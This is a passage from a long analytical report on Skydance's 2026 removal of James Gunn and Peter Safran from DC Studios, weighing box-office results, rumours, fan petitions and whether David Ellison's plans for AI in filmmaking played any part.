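*Supergirl* was also a small part of Warner's troubles. An insider told IndieWire that the film unit's estimated losses were almost $1 billion. If that total includes *Supergirl*, the film accounts for about a seventh of it. Roberts mentions two other big flops, the Tom Cruise film *Digger* and *The Bride!*. Michael De Luca and Pamela Abdy oversaw the films responsible for most of the remaining losses, and Ellison replaced them too. He seems to have wanted new people throughout the film business, whatever he thought of DC.

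Replacing two executives with one saves little for a company that wants to cut $6 billion a year. If Gunn and Safran together cost $30 million a year (a made-up figure that is probably too high), dropping both without a successor would save only 0.5% of that target. The cost argument makes more sense if it is about future budgets. An owner alarmed by Warner's losses would want closer control over which films DC approved and how much it spent on them. But that argument is hard to separate from the complaint about power.

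### Three films and a ten-year plan

One objection is that three films are too few to judge a ten-year plan. Safran made this point when *Supergirl* opened, telling *The New York Times* that the film was "just one component of a broader, long-term strategy". A Warner insider gave TheWrap the same defence. *Superman* had also grossed more than any Marvel film released in 2025, the first time a DC film had done so since *The Dark Knight* in 2008.

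*Clayface* strengthens the objection. Xinhua's *"Clayface" tops North American box office in opening weekend* (2026) gives its worldwide opening as $43 million and its CinemaScore grade as A-, and 75% of reviews were favourable. Within two weeks it had earned two and a half times its opening-weekend total. *Supergirl* opened to $68 million and never reached twice that. Audiences seem to have recommended *Clayface* but not *Supergirl*.

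Three films are weak evidence of whether a studio head is good at the job. Suppose that a good head succeeds with 60% of films and a mediocre one with 40%. Two successes and one failure are then only 1.5 times as likely under the good head. So if *Superman* and *Clayface* both count as successes, the record favours Gunn and Safran only slightly.

Ellison could reasonably reply that the count gives every film equal weight, although *Supergirl* probably lost more than *Superman* earned. Waiting for better evidence would also be expensive, since five more films at $200 million each would cost $1 billion before marketing, and Skydance has a great deal of debt. An owner can also look at scripts, schedules and budgets, which may be more informative than ticket sales from three films.

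*Clayface* is also weak evidence for the ten-year plan, because the film wasn't part of it. The horror director Mike Flanagan wrote the script without a commission and sent it in, and the film moved ahead of others already planned. Gunn and Safran deserve credit for recognising its potential. Roberts (2026), in *James Gunn And Peter Safran's DC Exit Exposes A Bigger Hollywood Problem*, calls their approach more daring than what other studios have done lately, and a cheap horror film about a minor villain is a fair example.

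The reply is weaker on timing. Gunn had finished filming *Man of Tomorrow*, so Skydance had already committed most of its production cost. The film's release in July 2027 would have given Ellison far better evidence within eight months, and he could have delayed approving anything expensive until then. His decision not to wait suggests that results were not the whole reason, and that he wanted someone else in charge however the film performed.

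### When Ellison decided

The reports of advance planning also support this explanation. If the insiders who spoke to Fuster and Gonzalez are right that Ellison's plan predates the merger, he made it when Gunn and Safran had released only *Superman* and *Supergirl*, and the success of *Clayface* in late October did not change his mind.

An earlier, weaker sign appeared in December 2025, when *James Gunn And Peter Safran Confirmed To Be Staying On* repeated a report that Josh Greenstein, then a co-chair at Paramount, had met Zach Cregger, the director of *Weapons*, about a DC film Cregger wanted to make. Paramount did not own DC at the time, and *Supergirl* was six months from release. Greenstein is now one of Latcham's two bosses. The meeting suggests that Paramount's executives had their own ideas for DC before anything had gone wrong there, but executives often meet directors, and this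 falls well short of a plan to replace anyone.

Just after *Supergirl* opened, an unnamed agent outside the company told TheWrap that Gunn should be nervous and would probably not survive the merger. SlashFilm soon quoted the same agent, so the two articles reflect one person's opinion. The prediction was correct, but the agent did not claim to know what Ellison intended.

### The dispute over *Man of Tomorrow*

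Within days of the announcement, rumours spread that Skydance disliked *Man of Tomorrow* and meant to change it. If true, they would support the idea that Ellison removed Gunn because of his work. Gunn denied the rumours on Threads on Friday 13 November, writing that "no one from Skydance has even seen the movie". He added that only Safran and a small group of friends and family had seen it.

Inquisitr's *James Gunn says DC Studios owner has not seen Superman sequel* (2026) collects the rumours and attributes each to the outlet that repeated it. None has a named source:

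- Skydance would cut characters such as Supergirl and Blue Beetle from the finished film (TheWrap).
- It would recast Wonder Woman, or release *Man of Tomorrow* on streaming instead of in cinemas (TheWrap).
- Its executives were unhappy with the film and might order reshoots, possibly without Gunn (ScreenRant).
- Gunn would have no say over the final cut (ScreenRant).

If Gunn's denial is true, executives had not watched the film and could hardly have been unhappy with it. He is well placed to know who had seen it, and Skydance could easily contradict him if he were wrong, but he also has an obvious interest in protecting his film. *James Gunn Doesn’t Hold Back About ‘BS’ Rumors* (Swann, 2026) describes him rejecting earlier rumours about the film in mid-October, three weeks before he lost his job.

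But the denial covers only what had happened so far. Loving (2026) reports it under the headline *James Gunn Debunks Rumor 'Man of Tomorrow' Needs 'Sweeping Changes' From Skydance*, which presents the matter as settled, although Latcham had not yet started work and could still ask for changes. It is not publicly known whether Gunn has a contractual right to the final cut.

The streaming rumour is the least plausible financially. If the sequel sold only as many tickets as *Superman*, Skydance would give up about $309 million by keeping it out of cinemas. The company still has the film scheduled for a cinema release.

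If the denial is accurate, it also rules out the finished *Man of Tomorrow* as Ellison's reason for removing Gunn. He might have disliked the script or the budget, but there are no reports that he did.

### What may happen to the DCU

The day after the announcement, *DC Studios Will "Dismantle" James Gunn's DCU* (2026) repeated a report that Skydance would dismantle the shared universe after *Man of Tomorrow* and *The People vs Gorilla Grodd*. Roberts (2026), in *James Gunn's DC Universe Is Being 'Dismantled'*, also described such a plan, but more cautiously, writing that Skydance "apparently" intends it. Skydance has not confirmed it.

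Sanford expects nearly the opposite. He would be surprised by a complete restart because he thinks the casting has been good, and he predicts that Skydance will expand the DCU once *Man of Tomorrow* is out. This is also a guess. The sequel would make a clean break awkward because it includes Hawkgirl, Mister Terrific, Blue Beetle and John Stewart, one of the heroes of the HBO series *Lanterns*. Unless they are cut, audiences will see much of the DCU again next summer.

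Latcham had not announced his plans when he took over. The day before he started, *Jeremy Latcham Becomes DC Studios CEO Tomorrow* (2026) argued that he needed to make announcements on subjects including Batman, Wonder Woman and the future of the television series. Wonder Woman and Batman are the kind of famous characters that critics accused Gunn and Safran of neglecting, so early films about them would be the clearest sign of a change in direction.

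Batman is the most complicated case. Matt Reeves planned a trilogy outside the DCU starring Robert Pattinson, but stepped away from directing the second film for personal reasons, and Steven Soderbergh replaced him. *Variety*, quoted by Wilding, says it is now unclear whether the trilogy will continue. If Latcham keeps the shared world, he needs a Batman who belongs to it, which makes *The Brave and the Bold* more urgent. If he drops it, Pattinson could be the only Batman in cinemas.

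Superman's future is also uncertain. Gunn wanted to make a trilogy, with a film featuring the character every two years, but he has not said whether his new DC writing assignment is the third film.

A rumour that Skydance might sell DC deserves little weight without better evidence. Skydance has so much debt that it might consider a sale, but Ellison had just told investors that famous characters would become more valuable, and he had recruited a new president to run DC.

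## The case that the removal and the AI plans belong together

The reported reasons for the removal include money, power and the choice of characters, but not AI. The idea that AI was also a reason comes in large part from how outlets covered the news. GamesRadar+ began its headline of 10 November with "After ousting James Gunn" and followed it immediately with Ellison's remark about AI. This wording attributes both the removal and the remark to Ellison, so someone who reads only the headline could easily assume that one led to the other.

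Bradley Russell is more careful in the article itself. He writes that Gunn and Safran "departed" and that Ellison spoke about AI "not long after". Later he says the AI news comes "off the back of a shocking DC shakeup", which again describes the order of events. He says it is unclear how much Skydance's upcoming projects will use AI, and he doesn't suggest that DC films will use more of it under Latcham. He also repeats a report from TheWrap that Ellison was discussing Latcham for the job before the merger closed, which would put the plan well before the call.

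The headline gets the order of events right. It probably includes Gunn's name because readers of a games and film site know him better than they know Ellison.

### How other outlets handled the two stories

GamesRadar+ took its AI quotation from The Verge, a technology site. InternetUA's *Гендиректор Paramount Skydance* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of The Verge's report, deals only with AI and does not mention Gunn. It covers the comparison with CGI, the *Terminator* budgets, the tools in development, and Ellison's view that live events matter more because AI-made content cannot easily replace them. Summaries can leave things out, but one this detailed would probably have mentioned the removal if The Verge had made it part of the AI story.

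*MARS Magazine* covered both events in one article and welcomed the removal. Strange complains that Gunn ran DC Studios as though he were its Walt Disney, filtering every meaningful creative decision through himself, which Strange says isn't a studio chief's job. He discusses AI under a separate heading and calls Ellison's comments the biggest news from the call apart from Gunn. He is fairly hopeful about those too. If Skydance really uses AI to make effects cheaper under the direction of human artists, he thinks, many people in Hollywood will worry less about their jobs. But he presents the removal and the AI plans as two separate pieces of news from the same day.

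TheWrap kept Gunn's removal and the AI plans apart. *Paramount Swings to $73 Million Profit in Q3* (Manfredi, 2026) led with the profit and Paramount+'s 82.2 million subscribers, and mentioned neither Gunn nor AI in its headline or summary. The next morning's analysis by Fuster and Gonzalez covered DC's leadership, and TheWrap filed it under business, culture and film, though the site has an AI topic page. At Cartoon Brew, Lang connected the AI remarks to Skydance's debt and layoffs, and did not mention Gunn in the headline or summary.

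This separation is only weak evidence against a link. Newsrooms divide work by subject, so a film reporter covers the removal while someone else covers the results, and both could miss a connection.

### The critics of the removal

The A.V. Club's *James Gunn is simply too powerful for Skydance* (2026) goes furthest in treating the removal as a sign of how Ellison sees filmmaking. The writer, Sam Barsanti, says Gunn had "a point of view", which his billionaire boss didn't need. He calls the removal little more than a business decision and compares it to the work of Lex Luthor, the businessman who is Superman's enemy.

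Barsanti thinks *Superman* did reasonably well but wasn't the hit Warner had hoped for, and he prefers the television series to the films. But he doubts that Gunn and Safran would have chosen to leave so much unfinished, and he notes that Gunn's farewell post names neither Latcham nor Ellison. He also says Skydance may have disliked the kind of films they made, and cites the complaint that *Superman* was too "woke". AI does not appear in the article's headline, its subtitle or his account of how the two men lost their jobs.

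On 30 November, The A.V. Club widened the charge to Ellison's whole career as a producer. In *David Ellison's long slow war against the nerds*, Alex Cranz argues that he habitually mishandles "nerd" franchises, meaning science fiction, fantasy and similar series with passionate followings online. Her examples include the *Star Trek* films and *Terminator Genisys* (2015), which she says broke even only because of foreign ticket sales. After Ellison bought Paramount, the company ended or cancelled every *Star Trek* series in production without explanation. Cranz gives two possible reasons, neither of which involves AI. She thinks the reason was probably money, since both of Ellison's big purchases loaded the company with debt, but she reports that Robert Picardo, an actor in *Starfleet Academy*, thinks it had more to do with politics and hostility to diversity.

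Some of the essay's claims are disputable. Cranz calls *Star Trek Into Darkness* a critical disaster, but most reviews in 2013 were favourable. She says Ellison's only big franchise successes have been series like *Mission: Impossible* and *Top Gun*, while Fortune also credits him with *Transformers* and *Sonic the Hedgehog*, which surely count as nerd franchises by her definition.

Roberts published SlashFilm's criticism before either essay appeared, at 3:51 p.m. New York time on 9 November. That was about 15 minutes before TheWrap's results story, so he was almost certainly not responding to anything Ellison said on the call. He found it refreshing that Gunn took chances on little-known characters while other studios exploited popular IP as much as they could. He now expects DC to fall back on heroes with proven appeal.

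Roberts also concedes that Gunn and Safran's approach seemed ill-advised from the start. They kept parts of the previous DC film series, which had ended with a string of flops, but dropped most of its characters and storylines. By then, superhero films were already losing their appeal.

### Timing, outlook and cause

Someone who says that the removal and the AI plans belong together could mean any of three things:

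- **Timing:** the two pieces of news came out close together.
- **Shared outlook:** both decisions reflect the same view of how a studio should make films.
- **Cause:** Ellison removed Gunn and Safran, at least partly, because of his plans for AI.

One way to separate the last two is to imagine that generative AI did not exist. If a chief executive with Ellison's outlook would still have replaced Gunn, the outlook rather than AI explains the removal. The causal claim is true only if Gunn would probably have kept his job without the AI plans, or at least had a better chance of keeping it.

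| Article | Main subject | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| GamesRadar+ | The removal and the AI remarks | Timing |
| Strange | The removal and the AI remarks, as separate news | Timing |
| InternetUA, on The Verge's report | The AI remarks | None |
| Manfredi | The quarterly results | None |
| Fuster and Gonzalez | The removal and Ellison's planning | None |
| Lang | AI, debt and layoffs | Part of a shared outlook |
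| Roberts | Gunn's risks with obscure characters | Part of a shared outlook |
| The A.V. Club, 10 November | Gunn's point of view | Part of a shared outlook |
| The A.V. Club, 30 November | Ellison's record with franchises | Part of a shared outlook |

The timing claim is true, but it is very weak evidence for the other two. Ellison has promoted AI to investors since at least 2024, so almost anything Skydance announced on the day of an earnings call was likely to coincide with a remark about AI. He may not have chosen the subject. One of the passages that Strange quotes begins "Regarding how AI will reshape our business, the answer is significantly", which sounds like a reply to an analyst's question.

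### The argument for a shared outlook

The critics each supply a part of this argument, and none of them seems to have put the whole of it in print. Assembled, it runs like this:

1. Ellison removed a studio head with a strong creative voice.
2. He prizes franchise IP, lower costs and audience testing.
3. AI serves all of those aims.
4. So the removal and the AI plans express one view of filmmaking, in which executives with good data decide more and individual artists decide less.

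Barsanti's essay is the best support for the opening premise, but Gunn still has a creative voice at DC. Output Lag's *James Gunn is out at DC Studios* (2026) reported on the day of his removal that he remains a writer and producer there. Ellison took away his authority over everyone else's DC films.

Some critics thought Gunn had too much creative influence. Den of Geek's *Supergirl Proves That the DCU Needs to Be Bigger than James Gunn* said that the director Craig Gillespie seemed to be emulating Gunn, down to the distracting use of pop songs, and that the DCU needed more than "James Gunn clones" behind the camera. On this view, Gunn's style was crowding out those of other directors, and removing him might make room for them. Even if it does, Ellison still took control of DC away from a filmmaker and gave it to an executive who reports to other executives.

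There is plenty of evidence that Ellison values franchises. Skydance told shareholders in a letter that its strategy is "anchored by the strength of our franchises". The letter names nine films for 2027, seven of which belong to existing series, including *Sonic the Hedgehog 4*, *A Quiet Place Part III* and *The Lord of the Rings: The Hunt for Gollum*. However, five of those seven are Warner films, and Ellison had owned Warner for only a month, so they are better evidence of the previous management's taste than of his.

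Ellison's promise to keep making original films like *Sinners* also counts against the premise, though a promise is easy to make. Gunn was a franchise filmmaker too, which is more awkward for the critics. Every film he released at DC Studios used characters the company already owned. He and Ellison may have disagreed about which characters to use, but both believe in franchises.

Skydance's savings target shows that Ellison wants lower costs, though the spending plans that Cheng and colleagues report would hardly leave the studios short of funds. Gunn was careful with money too, as his rule about finished scripts and his interest in low-budget horror films show.

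Gunn and Ellison seem to differ more sharply on testing. Under Gunn's rule, the filmmakers settle the story before shooting, whereas Ellison's idea of testing many versions would let audiences help settle it. A head of DC who was also a director might well have resisted that. This is probably the most persuasive part of the critics' case, because it identifies something in Ellison's plans that a person with a strong creative voice could obstruct. But the reported cuts to *Supergirl* after test screenings suggest that Gunn did let audiences influence the edit. And if the many versions were cheap drafts, a writer could use them to finish a script before filming, which would fit Gunn's rule.

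AI could clearly help with costs and testing, and Ellison himself says it makes franchise IP more important. But he also says it could make original films affordable. If the same tools suit both cautious and adventurous studios, his enthusiasm for them is weak evidence of which kind he wants to run.

As head of Warner Bros. Discovery, David Zaslav promoted AI while giving Gunn and Safran the freedom to run DC. The Ankler counted eight mentions of AI on a single call with investors, including a promise to use it to raise productivity in "all facets of business operations". The comparison with Ellison is imperfect, because the uses The Ankler lists for Zaslav were mostly in advertising and recommendations, while Ellison has gone further by imagining AI in the making of the films themselves.

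Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires a fourth, that a strong creative voice gets in the way of franchises, savings and testing. It sometimes does, but Marvel made a great deal of money by letting Gunn make *Guardians of the Galaxy* in his own style, when few people outside comics had heard of its characters. A studio that cared only about the value of its franchises could reasonably hire someone like him, as Warner did.

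The outlook is also very common in Hollywood. Studio heads were favouring famous characters, cutting budgets and holding test screenings long before Ellison became a producer. He may well share their outlook, but that doesn't explain why he removed Gunn when Zaslav, under many of the same pressures, kept him. Ellison would instead say that cheaper tools give artists more freedom and that DC simply needed another manager. A shared outlook is a fair but loose interpretation of his two decisions.

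### From a shared outlook to a cause

The claim that the AI plans led to Gunn's removal has to explain how. The obvious explanation is that he obstructed the plans by refusing to use the tools or to let executives test versions of his films, which would also explain the complaints about his power. But the critics who describe his independence do not connect it to AI, and the accounts of clashes with Skydance attribute them to other causes.

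AI could also have contributed to the removal indirectly, by changing how Ellison values DC. If he believes that AI will make famous characters scarcer and more valuable, he has more reason to want close control of Batman and Wonder Woman, and less patience with a plan that devotes years to minor characters. This would be true even if Gunn had no objection to the software. The argument is harder to dismiss because it relies only on something Ellison said publicly and on the well-supported complaint about power.

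The link is hard to confirm, though, because Ellison had built much of his success on familiar series and his company needed money. Either would give him reason to want more Batman films sooner, even without AI.

David Ellison would also have a reason to promote AI to investors whoever was running DC. Barmack points out that Ellison's father, Larry, is betting heavily on the technology through Oracle's data centres, and that Larry's fortune also supports Skydance's finances.

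## How fans and filmmakers reacted

The most visible protest against the removal was a petition to bring back Gunn and Safran, which passed 250,000 signatures within a week. AI was not among the organiser's complaints, nor was it why other fans were pleased to see Gunn go. Ellison's remarks on AI were part of a years-long argument in Hollywood that mostly did not involve DC.

### The petition

The petition went up on the website Change.org on 9 November, the day of the announcement. The organiser, who writes simply as "a DC fan", addressed it to the leaders of Warner Bros. and Skydance and called it *Keep James Gunn and Peter Safran as heads and co-presidents* of DC Studios. (They were co-chairmen and co-chief executives, not co-presidents.)

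The petition's organiser politely asks Skydance to reconsider the change and "explore keeping" the pair in charge so that they can carry out their plans for Superman and the other characters. The organiser also asks the company to listen to fans before it makes further major changes, and says the petition is not an attack on the new executive.

The organiser mostly argues for patience, conceding that *Supergirl* did badly and that studios need successful films, but thinks one disappointment shouldn't end a creative direction. DC has changed course several times, and people may hesitate to follow another set of characters if they expect the story to stop halfway. This is a reasonable commercial argument as well as a sentimental one, though Ellison could reply that audiences stayed away from *Supergirl* months before Skydance had changed anything.

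The organiser also lists the disagreements with Skydance that the trade press had reported, describing them as accounts from industry sources that are not all officially confirmed. Neither the listed disagreements nor the requests concern AI.

Supporters left more than 8,600 comments on the petition. *DCU Change.org Petition to Reinstate Gunn & Safran Reaches a Big Milestone* (Lealos, 2026) quotes two of them. A commenter named David believes the DCU hasn't yet had an outright bad project. Another, Naomi, has been a DC fan for only a couple of years. She was excited by the new characters and would be heartbroken if their story stopped growing. Both write about the stories, and neither mentions how Skydance makes films.

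The total was more than 201,000 signatures on the evening of 14 November, Lealos reported. It was above 230,000 by the next morning, according to *Petition To Bring James Gunn Back As DC Studios Co-CEO* (Wilding, 2026). The latest reported figure is more than 250,000 on 16 November, from *Petition Demanding James Gunn And Peter Safran's DC Studios Return* (Mathai, 2026).

A fan account called DC Film News claimed that 121,490 people had signed in a single day. If so, about 60% of the first 201,000 signatures came that day. The pace had dropped a good deal by 16 November, when the petition had added roughly 20,000 signatures in about 32 hours. The rate is approximate because the news stories gave rounded figures. A slowdown would be normal, since a petition first reaches the people who already care about the subject.

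Skydance does not appear to have responded, and Latcham started work on schedule. The company could still give the signers some of what they want without reinstating anyone, for instance by keeping the cast or letting Gunn write the third Superman film.

### What the signatures measure

A quarter of a million people signed the petition, which is a lot for a dispute about who runs a film division. Signing takes only a minute, but these people had to hear about the petition, care about the outcome and give their names. The total shows that Gunn and Safran have many committed supporters.

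The petition's 250,000 signatures don't show what share of DC fans want Gunn and Safran back, because a petition doesn't count people who disagree or don't mind. Suppose DC has 10 million fans worldwide (an invented number, since nobody has a reliable count). If 90% of them wanted the pair back, fewer than 3% of those supporters would have had to sign to reach 250,000. If only 5% did, half would have had to sign. The second case requires much more enthusiasm, but the total alone cannot rule it out, whereas a survey of randomly chosen fans could.

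The number of signatures also looks smaller beside the audience for the films. *Superman* took about $618 million, so if a ticket cost $10 on average, cinemas sold about 62 million tickets, and the signatures equal 0.4% of that. Most people who saw the film probably couldn't say who runs DC Studios, and their opinion matters more to Skydance's income than the signers' opinion does.

Lealos compares the campaign with a petition to restore the Snyderverse. Before Gunn, DC's films mostly followed the direction set by Zack Snyder, who made *Man of Steel* and *Batman v Superman*. The Snyderverse petition has collected about 79,000 verified signatures since January 2021. Lealos says the new petition has almost three times as many, though at 201,000 it was closer to two and a half times. He thinks this proves that a very vocal group may be smaller than its members believe.

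The comparison is suggestive, but the petitions appeared in different circumstances. Gunn's supporters were reacting to widely covered news from that day. Snyder's supporters were asking Warner to revive a series it had already moved away from, and they had other petitions to sign. A 2017 petition for Snyder's cut of *Justice League* gathered about 180,000 signatures, and Warner released that version in 2021.

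Fake accounts can also make online campaigns look bigger than they are. In 2022 *Rolling Stone* reported that research commissioned by Warner's then owner had found that at least 13% of the accounts in the online conversation about the Snyder cut were fake. There is no sign of anything similar in the Gunn petition.

### Whether petitions work

Lealos expects the petition to change nothing, since Ellison seems to have planned the removal for a long time and Gunn has said he is ready to go back to making films. However, Disney once reversed a decision to fire Gunn. It dropped him from the third *Guardians of the Galaxy* film in July 2018 over old offensive jokes on Twitter, and more than 400,000 people signed a petition to bring him back. Disney rehired him for the film in March 2019.

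| Petition | Signatures | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rehire Gunn at Marvel, 2018 | More than 400,000 | Disney rehired him eight months after firing him |
| Keep Gunn and Safran, 2026 | More than 250,000 in a week | Latcham took over on schedule |
| Release Snyder's *Justice League*, 2017 | About 180,000 | Warner released it in 2021 |
| Restore the Snyderverse, 2021 | About 79,000 | Warner replaced it with the DCU |
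| Remove Gunn and bring back Henry Cavill | 4,765 when Sportskeeda reported it | Gunn stayed and cast a new Superman |

The circumstances probably mattered more than the sizes in this table. In 2018 Disney still had a film to make, Gunn had written the script, and no other director had taken his place. He had also apologised, which gave the company a respectable way to change its mind. When Warner agreed to finish Snyder's film, it was launching a streaming service and wanted to attract subscribers. In each case the fans were asking for a single film, and the studio had its own reasons to make it.

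Gunn and Safran's supporters want them reinstated, which would be harder to achieve than what the 2018 campaign sought. Ellison would have to dismiss an executive he has just recruited, restore the DC job to its old rank, and give it to two men whose authority people at Skydance reportedly resented. One of the two says he is relieved to be rid of the job. The 2018 campaign is a better precedent for getting Gunn another Superman film than for getting him his executive job back.

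### The fans who were glad

Strange writes that Gunn's many critics "finally got their wish". By his account, they thought Gunn cared more about his own creative whims than about building a coherent DC universe for a wide audience, and that he gave too much work to friends. They also disliked how visible he was on social media, where he had a higher profile than most of his films' stars.

The complaint that Gunn casts his friends has some basis. He cast his wife, Jennifer Holland, and his brother Sean in DC projects, although both had appeared in *The Suicide Squad* before he ran the studio. Directors often work with the same people, usually without objection, but it is more awkward when the director also runs the studio, because the studio head would normally be the person to question the choice.

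Gunn's presence on social media probably helped him as much as it hurt him. He answered fans' questions and corrected rumours himself, which is unusual for a studio head. Some people found this tiresome, but others must have felt they knew him, which very likely helped the petition spread so fast.

Wilding makes a more businesslike case for the change. He concludes from various reports that Gunn and Safran were spending too much and earning too little, and thinks DC Studios may not have come close to a profit in three years. He also says most of their projects earned good reviews and praise from fans. A fan could therefore enjoy the films and still want someone else to run the studio.

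Some of Gunn's opponents had wanted him out almost from the beginning. The petition that Sportskeeda describes came from fans of Henry Cavill, who played Superman in Snyder's films and had announced his return shortly before Gunn and Safran took over. They wanted Gunn removed and Cavill back in a trilogy. Gunn has now been removed, but David Corenswet is still Superman in *Man of Tomorrow*.

Mathai finds it ironic that Gunn's supporters have adopted the methods of Snyder's fans, since Gunn succeeded Snyder in setting DC's direction and the two are close friends. The rivalry was always more between their fans than between the directors.

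No petition or poll reliably shows how many fans welcomed the change in November. The 4,765 signatures against Gunn come from a much earlier dispute, before he had released a film as head of DC, so comparing them with the 250,000 would not show how fans were divided over the change.

### The anger at David Zaslav

David Zaslav, the former head of Warner Bros. Discovery, was an odd target for Gunn and Safran's supporters because he had hired both men and given them their independence. Ray (2026) reports in *David Zaslav Torched for Praising James Gunn After DC Firing* that when Zaslav wished Gunn well after the announcement, several fans blamed him for what had happened. One told him, "This is your fault." Another complained that he had wanted to sell in the studio's most profitable year.

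The fans are right that the sale made the removal possible, since Ellison would have had no say in who ran DC if Warner had stayed independent. But Zaslav did not simply choose Ellison. Warner had first agreed to sell its studios to Netflix. Shareholders also had to approve the deal, and they had an obvious reason to accept the higher offer.

The point about timing is weaker. A good year is usually the best time to sell a company because buyers pay more. Warner's film unit then had a terrible 2026, so the timing was excellent for shareholders, though someone who cared mainly about the DCU would see it differently.

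"Torched" is a strong word for criticism from several fans, and a handful of angry replies is weak evidence of general opinion. The replies do show that some of the anger was about the sale of the company, and the remarks Ray puts in the headline and subheading are about ownership and profit.

### Ellison's word

A harsher judgement of Ellison appeared on 20 November in the headline of Cassidy (2026), *David Ellison's Word Said To Be "Increasingly Worthless"*. Cassidy writes that the affair damaged a reputation that was already shaky, and credits the underlying account to *Vulture*'s report on Ellison's habit of reassuring executives before he dismisses them. The headline does not name the speaker, who may be one of the unnamed Skydance sources in that report. The phrase is best treated as an anonymous opinion that reached fans through an entertainment site, rather than as the settled view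 of Hollywood.

The account fits other reports about Ellison. *David Ellison Finally Calls Mike De Luca and Pam Abdy* (Waxman, 2026) reports that in October the heads of Warner's film division learned from the press that they were losing their jobs, and that Ellison telephoned them only afterwards. A person with knowledge of the tense call said the response was "Good luck to you. I left you 39 movies."

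Gunn and Safran had more reason than De Luca and Abdy to feel misled. Besides the friendly meeting of 1 October, Ellison had visited the set of *Man of Tomorrow* earlier in the year and listened to their ten-year plan for the DCU. *DCU Shakeup Shocker* (Cassidy, 2026) says he seemed impressed and supported the plan, but Wilding, writing for the same site, says it seems not to have impressed him. Both could be right if Ellison was just being polite, and the *Vulture* account more or less accuses him of that.

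Reports differ on how Ellison broke the news. Wilding repeats a report that Gunn and Safran found out on the morning of the announcement, whereas *The Hollywood Reporter* described Ellison visiting their office three days earlier. If the visit took place, he treated them better in this respect than he had treated De Luca and Abdy, since he told them in person before the press knew.

Ellison did not have to praise a ten-year plan or invite the pair to carry on. Executives who ask during a merger whether their jobs are safe rarely get a candid answer, but he could have said that he was still reviewing the business, and they would have understood. His defenders could say that new owners almost always replace executives and cannot announce such plans before a replacement has signed, but that did not require him to reassure the pair.

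Even if "worthless" is an exaggeration, a reputation for empty assurances could hurt a studio. Much of its business with filmmakers depends on informal promises about things like release dates, marketing and how much executives will interfere. A director who doubts those promises can demand them in the contract or take the film to another studio. Skydance wants to release 30 films a year, so it needs many directors to agree to work with it.

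### What Gunn and his colleagues said

Gunn had more to complain about than any other filmmaker, but his complaints were about corporate work, not Skydance. *James Gunn Says He's 'Incredibly Relieved' After Exiting* (Taylor, 2026) describes his statement as bittersweet and quotes a second phrase from it in the headline, "trying, to say the least". He had good reasons to be tactful, since he still had one film to finish for the company and another to write. His supporters are asking Skydance to reinstate him, though he has not publicly asked for the job back.

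It is less clear how his colleagues felt. Kind words about Gunn, including Zaslav's good wishes, are not necessarily criticism of Skydance, because Ellison also praised him in the announcement of his removal. An actor in *Man of Tomorrow* could sincerely thank Gunn without saying whether he should run a studio, and anyone hoping for more work at DC has a reason to say no more than that.

The protest was clearer in 2018, when nine of the main actors in *Guardians of the Galaxy* signed an open letter saying that they fully supported Gunn, though they avoided attacking Disney. Dave Bautista, one of the nine, also criticised the company by name and said he would ask to leave the third film if it did not use Gunn's script.

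Actors had less to fight for in 2026. Gunn had lost an executive post but kept his film, so his cast did not face working for a replacement director. Skydance had not accused him of anything, so his friends had no need to defend his character.

Commentators were freer to criticise the company. Sarah (2026), in *Were James Gunn and Peter Safran fired from DC Studios*, raised the possibility that Gunn's politics did not suit the Ellisons, and essays in The A.V. Club attacked Ellison's treatment of popular culture more generally. These writers looked for a motive beyond ticket sales, but they did not conclude that it was AI.

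### Reactions to the AI remarks

It is unclear how many people liked or objected to Ellison's comments on AI. Strange was cautiously favourable, but that is only one columnist's view. The reaction to Gunn's removal is somewhat easier to gauge because it produced a petition with a running total.

Filmmakers were arguing about these ideas well before the call. James Cameron, whose *Terminator* Ellison used as his example, joined the board of the AI company Stability AI in 2024. The following year he said that effects-heavy films would survive only if studios could halve their cost. He wanted to do this by helping artists finish each shot twice as fast, not by laying off half of them. Cameron, who has made some of the most expensive films in history, was making a case close to Ellison's. Guillermo del Toro, by contrast, told the American broadcaster NPR in 2025 that he would rather die than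 use generative AI in his films. His objection is not about cost, so cheaper effects would presumably not change his mind.

The unions had also set out their position. In the agreements they reached in 2023:

- The Writers Guild secured a rule that studios cannot require writers to use AI.
- The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won requirements for consent and payment when a studio makes a digital replica of a performer.
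- The Directors Guild obtained a guarantee that generative AI would not take over its members' duties.

Those agreements, which ran until 2026, predate Ellison's remarks, so they only suggest what the unions might dislike about what he said. Members could accept much of what he said on the call, where he described AI as a tool for artists. They would have more trouble with the idea he raised in March of making a film 15 or 20 times. Directors have a contractual right to prepare their own cut before the studio changes it, and a producer who tested twenty versions first would undermine that right. Actors would want to know whether AI had altered their performances in any version.

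Visual-effects artists have the most direct stake in cheaper effects and, in many cases, the least protection. Most studios send this work to outside companies, where many workers have no union contract. Effects workers have only recently begun to organise; Marvel's own voted to join IATSE, the stage and film workers' union, in 2023. An effects artist could therefore agree with Ellison that films need to cost less and still worry about who would lose out.

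None of the main complaints about Gunn's removal was about AI. The petition's organiser wrote about continuity, Zaslav's critics wrote about the sale, and people who doubted Ellison's word cited broken assurances. Some of the 250,000 signers may also have had AI in mind, but most left no comment, and nothing in the petition's text suggested that AI was an issue.

A person could still connect Gunn's removal and Ellison's AI remarks through trust. Ellison's statement that AI will never replace artists is a promise about the future, much like his encouragement to Gunn and Safran. Anyone who thinks he misled the two men has some reason to want the promise to artists in writing, even if AI played no part in the removal.

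## Evidence for and against a link between leadership changes and AI

If Ellison removed Gunn and Safran because of his plans for AI, there should be some sign of it in the timing of the announcement, Gunn's record on AI, Latcham's record, or what happened to the company's other executives. A fact supports this explanation only if it is more likely with AI as a cause than without it.

| What to check | If AI plans drove the removal | If they did not |
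|---|---|---|
| Timing | The decision follows a dispute over AI, or Ellison ties DC's new leadership to it | The announcement follows the corporate calendar |
| Gunn's record | He refused tools that Skydance wanted, and someone reports the quarrel | He may dislike AI, but nobody involved mentions it |
| Latcham's record | He favours AI or has instructions to introduce it | Skydance chose him for his experience with superhero films |
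| Other leaders | Opponents of AI lose their jobs and supporters gain them | Jobs depend on the merger, results and whom Ellison already knows |

The published accounts contain no company document or statement from anyone involved citing AI as a reason, so the arguments on both sides rest on inference.

### The date of the earnings call

Skydance (2026) announced on 20 October that it would report its third-quarter results on 9 November. A year earlier, Paramount (2025) announced on 17 October that it would report on 10 November. Both reporting dates were the second Monday of November, so anyone familiar with the company would have expected the 2026 call on that date.

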